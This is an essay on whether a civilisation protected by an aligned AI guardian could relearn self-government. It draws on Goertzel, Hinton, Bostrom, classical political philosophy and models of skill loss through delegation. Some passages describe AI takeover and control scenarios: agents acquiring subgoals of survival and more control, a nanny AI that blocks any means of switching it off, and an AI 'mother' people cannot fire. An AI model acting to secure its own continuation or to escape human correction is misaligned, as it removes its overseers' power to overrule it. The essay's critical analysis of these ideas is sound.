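# Permanent guardianship by an aligned AI, and whether a protected civilisation could govern itself again

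## What guardianship by an aligned AI would be, and why it is proposed

Under guardianship by an aligned AI, a very capable artificial intelligence would protect humanity from its own worst mistakes, either for some centuries or permanently. Some researchers recommend this as a way through a dangerous period of technological development. Others expect machines to surpass people regardless of what anyone recommends, and think the best remaining outcome is a machine that cares about them. Most of the debate concerns whether such a machine would stay loyal. But even under a perfectly loyal protector, people who no longer need to run their own affairs may lose the ability to do so, and it is unclear whether a civilisation that had lived this way for generations could govern itself again.

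A guardian is an agent with both the power and the mandate to protect others from their own mistakes, unlike a conqueror, who may have the power without the mandate, or a respected adviser, who has no power. The ward is whoever is protected, who could be a child, an adult under a court order, a colony or, in this case, a civilisation.

An AI is aligned when it reliably acts for the good of the people it serves, or when it reliably acts on their wishes, and these two kinds of guardian would treat self-government differently. If the ward asks for its government back, a guardian that acts on its wishes returns it, while one that serves its good does so only if it judges that people will manage well enough. If the ward has grown comfortable and asks for nothing, the first guardian goes on governing indefinitely, while the second might start pushing reluctant people to practise governing themselves.

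Guardians also differ in how much they take over. A ruling guardian makes the ordinary decisions of government, even tax rates and where to build hospitals. One example is John Stuart Mill's good despot, who governs well and leaves his subjects nothing to decide. A backstop guardian leaves those decisions to people, who still argue, vote, and fix their own failed reforms. It steps in only to stop a disaster they could not recover from.

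### What a self-governing people needs

Self-governance means that a people makes, carries out and corrects its own collective decisions. Correction is part of the definition because every government makes mistakes, and a people that can make decisions but cannot notice and undo bad ones will not govern itself for long.

Self-government most obviously requires skill in judging public questions and carrying out the answers. No single person has much of this skill; it is spread among judges, engineers, tax inspectors, party organisers, and voters who can tell a plausible promise from an empty one.

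A civilisation needs working institutions as well as skill to govern itself. These are the courts, assemblies, offices, records and habits that turn many people's judgments into one decision that others obey. A country full of able administrators cannot govern itself if it has no accepted way of settling who is in charge.

People must also want to govern. The work is tedious and attracts a good deal of blame, and somebody has to want the job even when a guardian would do it better. Finally, the people must have the power to overrule the guardian, so that their decision stands when the two disagree. If the guardian always happens to agree with them, this power is never tested, and it is hard for them to tell whether they have it.

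These can fail separately, and fixing one does not fix the others. A guardian could run good schools of public administration whose graduates have no office to hold, or keep every parliament open and find that nobody stands for election.

### Goertzel's nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) set out an early and unusually concrete version of the idea. He was concerned about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and changes the world faster than people can follow. Nobody knew how to make the Singularity go well, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could stop technology from advancing towards it. So he suggested first building a less powerful AI to keep the planet under control while people worked on that problem.

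The nanny would be mildly superhuman, by which Goertzel means perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems covering the whole world, online and off. It would control a massive force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars, and home and building automation systems. It would be designed with an explicit set of goals and would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

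Goertzel lists seven such goals. The machine must have strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water and housing. It must stop anyone from developing technology that could keep it from pursuing its other goals. It must avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it must stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest it is misreading its instructions. Within 200 years, it must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

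Goertzel's nanny is meant to prevent catastrophe, but it would be more than a backstop, because it would have a ruler's reach and its duties would extend to health and supply. Its goals also mix the two senses of alignment, since abolishing disease serves people's good and deferring to a strong majority serves their wishes. That deference comes close to a veto, although the nanny itself would estimate what the majority would think, and people would have no way to issue an instruction. The rule against threatening technologies would presumably also cover any device for switching the nanny off, so of the four requirements, the power to overrule is the one the design satisfies least.

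He rests the case on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for those who would like to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology worldwide and head off radically dangerous events.
4. A nanny is a significantly easier thing to build than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity.
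5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the first four empirical and likely, though not certain. He calls the fifth, which makes the arrangement temporary, a value judgment.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a serious objection to the fourth. According to *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, they argued that making a nanny safe requires solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly superintelligence. We can set that objection aside if we assume alignment in order to examine dependence separately. But that assumption also removes Goertzel's reason for a time limit. He proposed the nanny as a stopgap until people knew how to build a superintelligence they could trust. If people already have one, his argument gives no basis for deciding when it should leave.

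Goertzel says he chose the nanny metaphor with care, because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. Yet in his design the nanny hands control to a cleverer machine, and the children never receive it. Growing up seems to consist of 200 years of research and development, after which people would have a much better idea of what is possible. He calls the figure of 200 somewhat arbitrary, chosen for convenience of discussion. He doesn't explain how people would become fit to govern in that time, and he describes no decisions that would pass to them as they improve and no test of whether they have. Their maturity doesn't determine when the guardianship ends. If they solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would still wait out the other 180. If the problems were unsolved after 200 years, people might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps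 with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control.

Elsewhere in the essay he likens the nanny's oversight to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. Unlike children in a nursery, chimps never grow up to be like the person supervising them. He replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw shortly after launch, too late to undo the launch.

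Goertzel said that this was a simplified sketch. He calls the nanny odious in the way that government is odious, a practical necessity given what people are like, and asks critics for a less odious alternative that is still moderately realistic. The abstract of the journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a nanny that has no leaving date and prevents the Singularity forever, rather than only delaying it.

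### Hinton's mother

Goertzel wants a guardian because people are dangerous to themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, arrives at guardianship for a different reason. He thinks AI far more intelligent than people is coming anyway, and asks what could make it kind.

In August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI, meaning a concern for people that outlasts the machine's dependence on them. He argued that technology companies want to keep humans dominant and AI submissive, and that this will fail. He expects any smart agent to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Such systems, he said, might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy (Egan, 2025, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only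 way humanity can survive*, CNN). His only evidence that the proposal can work is the case of a mother controlled by her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him calling this the only model there is of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said of AI, "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me," but admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

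At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, Hinton again compared people and advanced AI to a dependent child and its parent, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing the Spanish news agency EFE. The article reports that he also questioned whether developers could make the protective drive last in a system able to rewrite its own code. He had been more hopeful at another talk. According to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he argued that a caring AI could delete its care but would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer.

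A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds when it cries. She decides what to do about its distress, sometimes against the baby's furious opposition. A ward could likewise have a very responsive guardian without any power to overrule it. Hinton seems to regard this as a merit. Boran (2026), in a blog post on the proposal, quotes him as preferring a mother to an assistant because people can dismiss an assistant, but "you can’t fire your mother". Boran objects that people need governance and accountability from AI, not a dated view of motherhood. The complaint about accountability stands even without the sexual politics, because the governed have long corrected those who govern by dismissing them.

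Egan reports that at the same conference Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, called the mother analogy the wrong way to frame the matter. She asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to build collaborative relationships between humans and AI. Li raises a concern that Hinton leaves out, since a people might be safe and happy as babies and still have lost something it had reason to keep. But Li also described AI as a powerful tool, and Hinton's argument is that it will stop being one. If he is right, her principle identifies what people could lose but doesn't yet explain how they could keep it. Shear's proposal has a similar gap, because it needs some reason for the stronger partner to keep listening.

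Hinton's published remarks mostly suggest that he does not expect humanity to outgrow the care of an AI mother, as a baby outgrows its mother's. One of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, describes the AI as wanting humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". In the talk that TMTPost covered, he spoke of mothers whose disabled child will never be as smart as they are, and who still want the child to do the best it can. The gap in intelligence is permanent in this comparison, but the child may still become largely independent. Many people who will never match their parents' abilities run their own households, and the parents who love them work hard to make that possible. Hinton's remarks leave open whether the AI mother would do the same or would simply keep everyone content.

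The mother-and-baby analogy is also misleading because humanity, unlike a baby, has governed itself before. It did so for thousands of years, both well and badly, without being as intelligent as a superintelligence. Whether people could govern themselves again therefore depends on whether they can recover that ability, and they would not need to match the AI's intelligence to do so.

### Mistakes nobody survives

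The strongest reason for a people that can govern itself to accept a guardian starts from how people learn to govern. They learn largely by making mistakes, suffering the consequences, working out what happened and changing the rules. This works only if someone survives the mistake to learn from it.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares two calculations about nuclear explosions. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in it would react. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, destroyed much of the test equipment and poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind. Bostrom remarks that it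 was lucky the mistake was in the calculation about lithium and not the one about the atmosphere.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. As an example, he imagines that physics were slightly different and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No ban on research could have kept this secret for long, and people would have destroyed many cities.

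Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot monitor and stop their citizens reliably enough to make forbidden acts virtually impossible, and the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely. Most actors pursue their own interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

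Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which technology could devastate civilisation. In the first, which he calls "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want to cause it can do so. In the second, a few powerful states have a strong incentive to use enormous force, for instance because whoever strikes first is safe. In the third, great numbers of ordinary people each do a little damage that adds up to ruin, as with a much worse form of global warming. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of under 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world. In the fourth, a technology carries a hidden danger, and by bad luck even careful, well-coordinated people go ahead with it.

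The easy-nukes case challenges the hope that a guardian could leave once the people it protects have matured, because civic maturity describes most people and the danger comes from a few exceptions. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers, might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one such person or ten thousand to cause a catastrophe. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, halving the residual moves the world by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3 of one order, or roughly 7.5 per cent of the range. A people could therefore become far wiser on average and remain nearly as exposed. Bostrom adds that the world stays vulnerable permanently if no protective technology exists and nobody forgets the dangerous one.

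Nick Bostrom's general remedy is preventive policing good enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, together with global governance strong enough to restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software flagging suspicious behaviour for human officers to review. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not think people could safely wait until the danger was apparent. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A new method of mass killing might give only hours or days of warning.

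Bostrom does not propose an AI guardian, but the idea is an attractive extension of his argument because an aligned AI could replace the surveillance officers and would not abuse what it saw. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not reach an overall judgement on whether surveillance and global governance would be worth their dangers. One danger he names is that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. This would be a form of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very unlikely to change.

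Even if accepted in full, the argument supports less than Goertzel's nanny. It calls for the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns and to settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. Bostrom suggests that people might build such a system in advance and at first leave most of it unused. That is close to a backstop guardian, and it gives no reason to take taxes, schools or hospitals out of human hands. The threshold of devastation is also high enough to leave people room to learn from terrible errors. By Bostrom's figures, a loss of 15 per cent of humanity would be more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of world population. But a backstop against easy mass killing has to watch everybody all the time, and people living under such a system may not feel that their decisions are really their own,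 even if it rarely intervenes.

Hinton applies the same reasoning to AI itself. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his interview with the Guardian, in which he said, "If it takes over, you don’t get a second chance." People who accept a guardian to avoid an irreversible mistake should therefore make sure that accepting it is not also an irreversible mistake.

### What "can never relearn" would have to mean

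The fear is that a people that has lived long under a guardian can never relearn to govern itself.

Relearning means regaining an ability that was lost through disuse, so a civilisation can relearn self-government without governing as well as its guardian did. But the competence it once had will not be enough if technologies that spread during centuries of guardianship have made a single error devastating. The fair standard is therefore governing well enough to continue, and to correct its errors, in the world as it then is.

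A protected civilisation would be permanently unable to govern itself only if something kept preventing each new generation from regaining the ability. Disuse in one generation does not by itself disable the next. The adults who forgot how to govern die, and their grandchildren are born knowing no less about government than earlier generations were. The first peoples to make laws and hold assemblies had no one to teach them.

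Whether a protected civilisation can govern itself again is a separate question from whether it wants to or is allowed to. A people might be able to relearn self-government but never try, or its guardian might refuse to let it practise. Either condition might last for ever, and the difference could be slight for those living in it. But an unwilling people would need to change its mind, while a forbidden one would need a change in the guardian, or a guardianship designed from the start to end. Neither remedy would work for a people that was truly unable to relearn.

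The claim is true only if, after some moment, nothing the people or the guardian could do, however long they took, would produce a generation with the skill, the institutions, the wish to rule and the power to overrule the guardian, all together and at the level its world demands. Permanently losing any one of the four would be enough. The cause would have to persist or renew itself for as long as there are people. Examples are an inherited decline in human abilities, a world in which the first serious failure in practice kills everyone, an indifference to ruling that no upbringing could change, and a guardian built so that it cannot step down even when it judges that it should.

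## Why Mill, Tocqueville and Kant thought good rulers leave people unable to rule themselves

Guardianship might itself be one of those self-renewing causes. If people learn to govern only by governing, each generation raised under a guardian will be as untrained as the last, however well the guardian treats it. Immanuel Kant, Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill all argued for versions of this between 1784 and 1861, and they had mild or even excellent rulers in mind.

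### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill attacks a saying common in the Britain of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He supposes that the despot passes good laws, picks honest officials, keeps taxes light and runs fair courts. Mill points out that this would take an all-seeing monarch, correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, and he can hardly imagine anyone agreeing to do the job for long. Even if such a monarch were found and willing, he argues, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing everything for "a mentally passive people".

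His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Under absolute power, nobody but the ruler has any effective say in the country's common affairs.
2. Nearly everyone needs some prospect of practical use before they will think hard about anything. Mill excepts a few minds in each generation.
3. So people without a say will not study public questions seriously or train for offices they have no chance of holding. They may know a little about government, in the way that someone who has never handled a tool may know a little about carpentry.
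4. People care about the things they act for. Someone with nothing to do for the country stops caring about it.
5. So a people under a good despot loses both the judgement to govern and the interest in governing, and turns to private comfort and amusement.

None of these steps requires the despot to be bad. Mill thinks a good despot is worse for a civilised people, because he insists on making them manage their own affairs better than they know how, while a bad one may leave them alone once he has paid for his own pleasures. People also rebel against bad rulers. Mill says the despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius, because nearly two generations of mild slavery had left them without the spirit to resist a hateful one. On this reasoning, a better aligned AI guardian would leave people less able to govern themselves.

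An AI guardian might also train fewer people than Mill's monarch would, because it could do all the paperwork without clerks. Mill expected a despot to need a bureaucracy, whose members would at least learn some working rules of administration.

The argument also holds that taking part in public business educates people. Mill thought that sitting on a jury or holding a parish office made English shopkeepers and clerks weigh interests other than their own, and that the courts and assembly of Athens had raised the average citizen above the level of any other mass of people in history. His evidence for this is thin, because he inferred the Athenians' quality from the quality of the speeches that orators made to them. Recent decades of civil war and an emperor who commanded the army could explain the docility of the Romans under Augustus just as well as gentle treatment does. Some of Mill's other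 evidence is worthless, such as his remarks about the envy of "Orientals".

The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, which is plausible, but Mill overstates it. Many people work very hard at chess, although computers play far better and the games have no practical use. Chess players do have opponents and rankings, so perhaps people need an outcome that depends on their effort, whether or not it is useful. A guardian could let people determine plenty of outcomes like that.

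Mill considers a despot who keeps his power in reserve. This ruler allows a free press, lets people run their local affairs and consults elected councils, while keeping control of taxation and the final say. Mill agrees that this would remove a considerable part of the harm, since political ability could grow again, but he doubts that it would last. Once people can form and express opinions, a majority will sometimes oppose the ruler. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king. Otherwise he must crush the opposition or face a long conflict that he will eventually lose. The citizens, for their part, can never forget that he could take back their liberties.

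A backstop guardian would have fewer such quarrels, because it would leave taxes alone and defy the majority only to prevent a disaster. But Mill's monarch eventually loses because he rules through people, who can stop obeying him. A guardian that acted through its own machines might not have to give way.

### Tocqueville's protective power

Alexis de Tocqueville at first feared that modern democracies would fall under a despotism like ancient Rome's. After five more years of thought, he wrote in *Democracy in America* that he was just as worried, but about a different kind of power. The Roman emperors could take anyone's property or life, but their tyranny fell heavily on a few people and left most details of daily life alone. The power he now expected would reach everyone and hurt hardly anyone. He thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it, and wrote that democratic peoples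 would find in their rulers guardians rather than tyrants.

Tocqueville's reasoning starts with equality. Where nobody has much more wealth or rank than anybody else, individuals are weak and rather isolated, each absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures. A central power can then take over more and more of what they would otherwise arrange for themselves, such as their security, their supplies, their industry and even the division of their inheritances. Each service makes people's own choices slightly less useful and less frequent. Their will softens from lack of exercise, without being broken, until the nation resembles a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd.

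Tocqueville says this power would be like a parent's if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but that it tries to keep them in perpetual childhood. An aligned guardian need not have that aim, but its rule would still have that effect, because people get no practice at making the decisions it makes for them.

Mill begins with the nation's great affairs, but Tocqueville thinks it especially dangerous to take away people's freedom in small ones. Having to obey on rare, important occasions affects a small number of people, while having to obey in minor matters affects everybody every day, until they stop exercising their will at all.

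Suppose people voted every few years on the broad aims of government while an AI handled all the details. Tocqueville would greatly prefer this to an unelected guardian, but he did not expect such an arrangement to keep people capable of governing themselves. They would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, and voters who had given up the habit of self-government would soon be unable to choose well. His objection applies much less to a backstop guardian, provided that its precautions do not intrude daily on ordinary life.

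To counter this decline, Tocqueville wanted temporary bodies of private citizens to do part of the administration, along with elected local officers, strong voluntary associations, a free press and independent courts. He wrote that a state that was republican at the top and ran everything else from the centre would be a short-lived monster, and that its people would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master.

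### Kant and the walking cart

In "What is Enlightenment?" (1784), Immanuel Kant defines minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. Children are minors by nature, while adults who have the understanding but lack the courage to use it are minors through their own fault.

Kant thinks most adults stay minors because it is comfortable. If they can pay, they can rely on a book instead of their own understanding, a pastor instead of their own conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. Kant compares their guardians to people who keep toddlers in a walking cart, a wheeled frame that holds them up, and warn them of the dangers of walking alone. He says the danger is not so great, since they would learn to walk after a few falls. But the warnings frighten them out of trying, and people who have never tried to think for themselves really are unable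 to do so for the time being.

The words "for the time being" matter because Kant's minors have a real incapacity that practice would cure. He thought that few people escape it alone, but that a whole public almost inevitably will if its rulers leave it free, because a few independent thinkers, even among the guardians, will always spread the habit of thinking for oneself. The process is slow, and Kant did not think a revolution could speed it up, since new prejudices would replace the old ones.

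The only freedom Kant requires for this is the freedom to argue in public, as a scholar does before readers. He thinks this freedom may grow best under a ruler like Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had a large, well-disciplined army and could let his subjects argue as much as they liked, so long as they obeyed. Kant believes the habit of free thought gradually makes people capable of free action too, and eventually changes the government.

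Kant and Mill disagree about whether free debate is enough to prepare people to rule themselves. Kant would think that a guardian who permitted unlimited debate but kept every decision for itself was making its people fit for freedom. Mill would expect people to stop debating, because hardly anyone works out an answer that will have no effect. Kant was arguing mainly about religion, where a reader who changes his mind can act on it at once without holding any power, so his optimism is easier to believe there than on questions of tax or war.

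Kant's claim that people would learn to walk alone after a few falls assumes that they survive the falls. This is also a weak point in any case against a backstop guardian, which exists to prevent disasters that nobody would survive. But it does not follow that people need a guardian's help when they could recover from their mistakes.

### Dahl's doubts, with a perfect guardian

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, treats guardianship as a rival to democracy and devotes a chapter to criticising it. The idea goes back to Plato, who wanted trained philosophers to rule. Its defenders can agree that everyone's interests count equally, but they think some people know much better than others how to serve those interests, as a doctor knows more about illness than a patient.

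Dahl mainly doubts that such people exist. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile, he tested the idea on nuclear weapons, which seem a good case for leaving decisions to experts. Knowing how missiles work does not help anyone decide whether it is right to threaten a massacre in order to prevent one. Experts are not reliably better at weighing risks either. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a strain of flu is about to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but most choose the second when the same options are described in different words. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

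He also doubts that guardians would stay good. In *On Democracy* (1998), he argues that power corrupts and that the guardians are likely to become despots within a few years or generations. He asks who would choose them and their successors, and how anyone would dismiss a bad one.

Most of these objections no longer apply if the guardian has both knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that a superintelligence might appear to meet the standard of knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could meet, so his critique may rest on human limits. By assumption, an aligned AI would not be corrupt, and it might never need a successor.

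There is still a little reason to doubt that a guardian knows enough if it follows people's wishes, because it has to know how much risk they want to take. The flu example suggests that many people have no settled view on this until they have talked it over. A guardian that serves people's good avoids this difficulty, but only if there is a correct answer about how much risk they should take.

Dahl has two other objections that do not depend on the guardians' failings. He says people under guardianship have given their authority away rather than delegated it, so they can get it back only by revolution. He also thinks an ideal democracy is better than even an ideal guardianship, because making the laws one lives under is among the most basic freedoms, and under guardianship only the guardians have it. Rost cites a related point from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring a right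 to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

Yet Estlund also warns that a moral claim against being ruled by others may weaken when people lack the relevant competence, as the right against paternalism does. If Mill is right that guardianship wears away a protected people's competence, it would also weaken one of their grounds for objecting to it.

Mill's and Tocqueville's arguments hold almost entirely even if the guardian is perfect, because they are about what happens to the people it rules. The guardian's knowledge makes human effort less useful, and its virtue gives people no grievance to organise around. Rost tests superintelligent rule in six ways, including whether the governed could hold it accountable and correct it, but leaves effects on human agency and development for others to consider. Over time, those effects may determine whether a guardian passes some of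 his tests, because a people that has forgotten how to judge public policy will also find it hard to judge its guardian's record.

### Mill's exception for unready peoples

Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if a free nation chose it and the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom. He also accepted much longer despotism over peoples he considered "backward".

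Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), reconstruct the conditions Mill set for despotism. The despot must aim to improve the people and must succeed. The people must be unable to improve through persuasion and free discussion, and the despotism must end once they can. They would progress in stages. First they learn obedience and steady work. Then fixed laws replace the ruler's will, which leaves people room to manage their own affairs. Chiu and Taylor suggest that Mill's best example is the peasant who pays a fixed rent and keeps the rest of the crop, and so learns to plan. Later the people learn to resist local tyrants, come to think of themselves as a nation and send representatives to advise the ruler. By the end they have both the institutions and the character to run them.

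This is a serious defence of temporary guardianship, and it is more compatible with Mill's argument against the good despot than it may seem. Mill objected that a despot does people's thinking for them, and much of that objection doesn't apply to a ruler who keeps handing more of the thinking over to them.

Mill's theory is weakest, as Chiu and Taylor say, in explaining why any despot would work towards his own removal. Mill suggests that competition between authorities may force rulers to give their subjects more power. For colonies he relies on conscience and on impartial officials, such as those of the East India Company, which employed him. An aligned AI guardian that sincerely wanted people to govern themselves would fill this gap, because it would have a motive to give up power.

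The exception was also very useful to an empire, because it allowed Britain to rule India without Indians' consent for as long as British officials judged them unready, with no deadline. *They Are Children and We Are Men* summarises the political theorist Uday Mehta's charge that liberals such as Mill credited everyone with the capacity for self-government, then excluded whole peoples for lacking the cultural conditions to use it. Mark Tunick reads Mill more kindly, as a "tolerant imperialist" who did not want to force Indians into a Western mould, but even on that reading the ruler decides when people are ready to govern themselves.

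Mill's account of India is discouraging. Chiu and Taylor describe how the British, meaning to help Indian farmers, mistook a class of hereditary rent collectors in Bengal for landed gentry and made them landlords. The new landlords did nothing for their estates. Mill blamed the mistake on the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society unlike their own, a limit that a superintelligence might not share. As late as 1871, he reported that the government had only just resolved to give farmers in the northern provinces permanent holdings at fixed rents, an early step in his sequence.

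Another of Mill's examples is closer to a backstop guardian. Britain protected some Indian princes from invasion and revolt and left them to govern. Mill says that without either threat they became extortionate or helpless, and the result was half a century of tyranny and anarchy. He worked for the East India Company and had reasons to think badly of the princes. But if his account is roughly right, protection from their own subjects was largely what ruined their government. A backstop guardian would have to take care not to protect bad human governments in the same way, for instance by treating every uprising as a disaster.

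Mill's test would not justify placing present-day humanity under a ruling guardian to improve it, because people can still persuade one another. Only his exception for emergencies might apply. After several centuries of guardianship, however, people might be as unready to rule themselves as Mill supposed colonised peoples to be. His test could then justify the guardian's continued rule, even though that rule had made them unready.

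### What evidence could refute

Some of these claims are moral, and no experiment could refute them. Kant holds that a contract for perpetual guardianship is void even if a whole people agrees to it, because one age has no right to prevent the next from correcting its errors. He allows such an arrangement only for a short, definite time, and only while people remain free to criticise it. His objection to permanent guardianship would hold even if the wards turned out to be brilliant at politics. So would Dahl's claim that everyone should share in making the laws. Mill's belief that the improvement of the people is the main element of good government is also a value judgement, and someone who cares only about safety and comfort can reject it without making a factual mistake.

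Whether guardianship leaves people unable to rule themselves is a factual question. Mill would be wrong if people kept acquiring serious political knowledge for generations after their opinions stopped having any effect, and that would support Kant. Tocqueville would be wrong if people who had lost control of local and everyday matters still chose national leaders well. Dahl, who sided with Mill, called the claim that democracy develops people better than other systems "highly plausible but unproved", and thought it would be staggeringly difficult to measure human development well enough to test it.

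Despite his fears, Mill also predicts that any education fit for human beings will eventually make them demand control of their own actions. His example is the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whom the Jesuits had taught. If he is right, an aligned guardian that educates the people in its care well will eventually face a demand for self-government. Otherwise, good schools will not be enough to keep people wanting to govern themselves.

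None of the three philosophers argued that the loss would be permanent. Mill's second premise suggests it could be reversed, since people who neglect public questions because their answers change nothing should make an effort again when their answers count. He does not say how long that would take or how much damage beginners would do in the meantime, and a people that has stopped caring might refuse the chance to govern itself.

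## Models of how skills are lost to delegation and when they return

Mill did not say how long a people would need to become competent again once its decisions counted. Several mathematical models from 2026 deal with a simpler version of this problem, in which people can do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI, and lose skill when they delegate. The modellers had writing, programming and diagnosis in mind, not government, but their equations help distinguish being unable to relearn a skill from having no reason to practise it, two conditions that look alike from outside.

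### Delegation fixed by a rule

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a learner who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI. The learner's skill is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect unaided work. The share of tasks delegated is p. A third number, Δ, measures how strongly disuse wears skill away compared with how strongly practice builds it. Skill changes at the rate

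dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets is the gain from practice, which is larger when the learner does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The second is the loss from delegating. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rule fixes p. Skill then rises or falls until the gain and the loss cancel out, which happens at

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

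With Δ = 2, the value in most of Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations, a learner who delegates a fifth of the tasks ends up with 67 per cent of full skill. Delegating half leaves 33 per cent, and delegating four-fifths leaves 11 per cent. For any share below 100 per cent, learners who start with some skill all reach the same final skill level, however much they started with.

The loss is therefore reversible. If someone's skill has fallen to 11 per cent and the rule then cuts delegation from four-fifths to one-fifth, their skill rises to 67 per cent, the same level as if they had never delegated more than one-fifth.

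### Delegation that follows results

Left to themselves, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Huang and Vishnoi add a second equation for this:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θₐ is the AI's skill and κ is how quickly the learner changes habits. The two squared terms are penalties for the learner's errors and the AI's, so delegation grows as long as the AI makes fewer errors than the learner.

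Now skill and delegation affect each other. Less practice lowers skill, which makes the AI look better, which leads to still less practice. The loop can also run the other way, with more practice raising skill and reducing delegation. There are therefore two stable outcomes instead of one: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A dividing line separates the starting points that lead to each, so two learners who start close together but on opposite sides of it will end up at opposite extremes.

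The line passes through a saddle point, where both skill and delegation would stay still if nothing disturbed them, but where a small push can send the learner towards either outcome. At that point the learner is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share

p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

This rearranges the earlier formula to give the amount of delegation at which practice would keep the learner level with the AI. A learner who delegates more than that falls behind, and so has a reason to delegate even more.

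With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the saddle point lies at one-third delegation. It falls to 11 per cent for an AI of skill 0.8 and to about 5 per cent at 0.9. A person as skilled as the 0.9 AI would slide into dependence after delegating little more than one task in twenty. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI approaches perfection, the saddle point approaches zero and almost all starting points come to lead to dependence. This closely parallels Mill's suspicion of good despots, since people can safely delegate less to a better AI.

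Which of the two versions applies depends on the kind of aligned guardian a people has. A guardian that acts on people's wishes would presumably let them delegate as much as they liked, which is the dangerous case, while one that acts for their good could set a limit.

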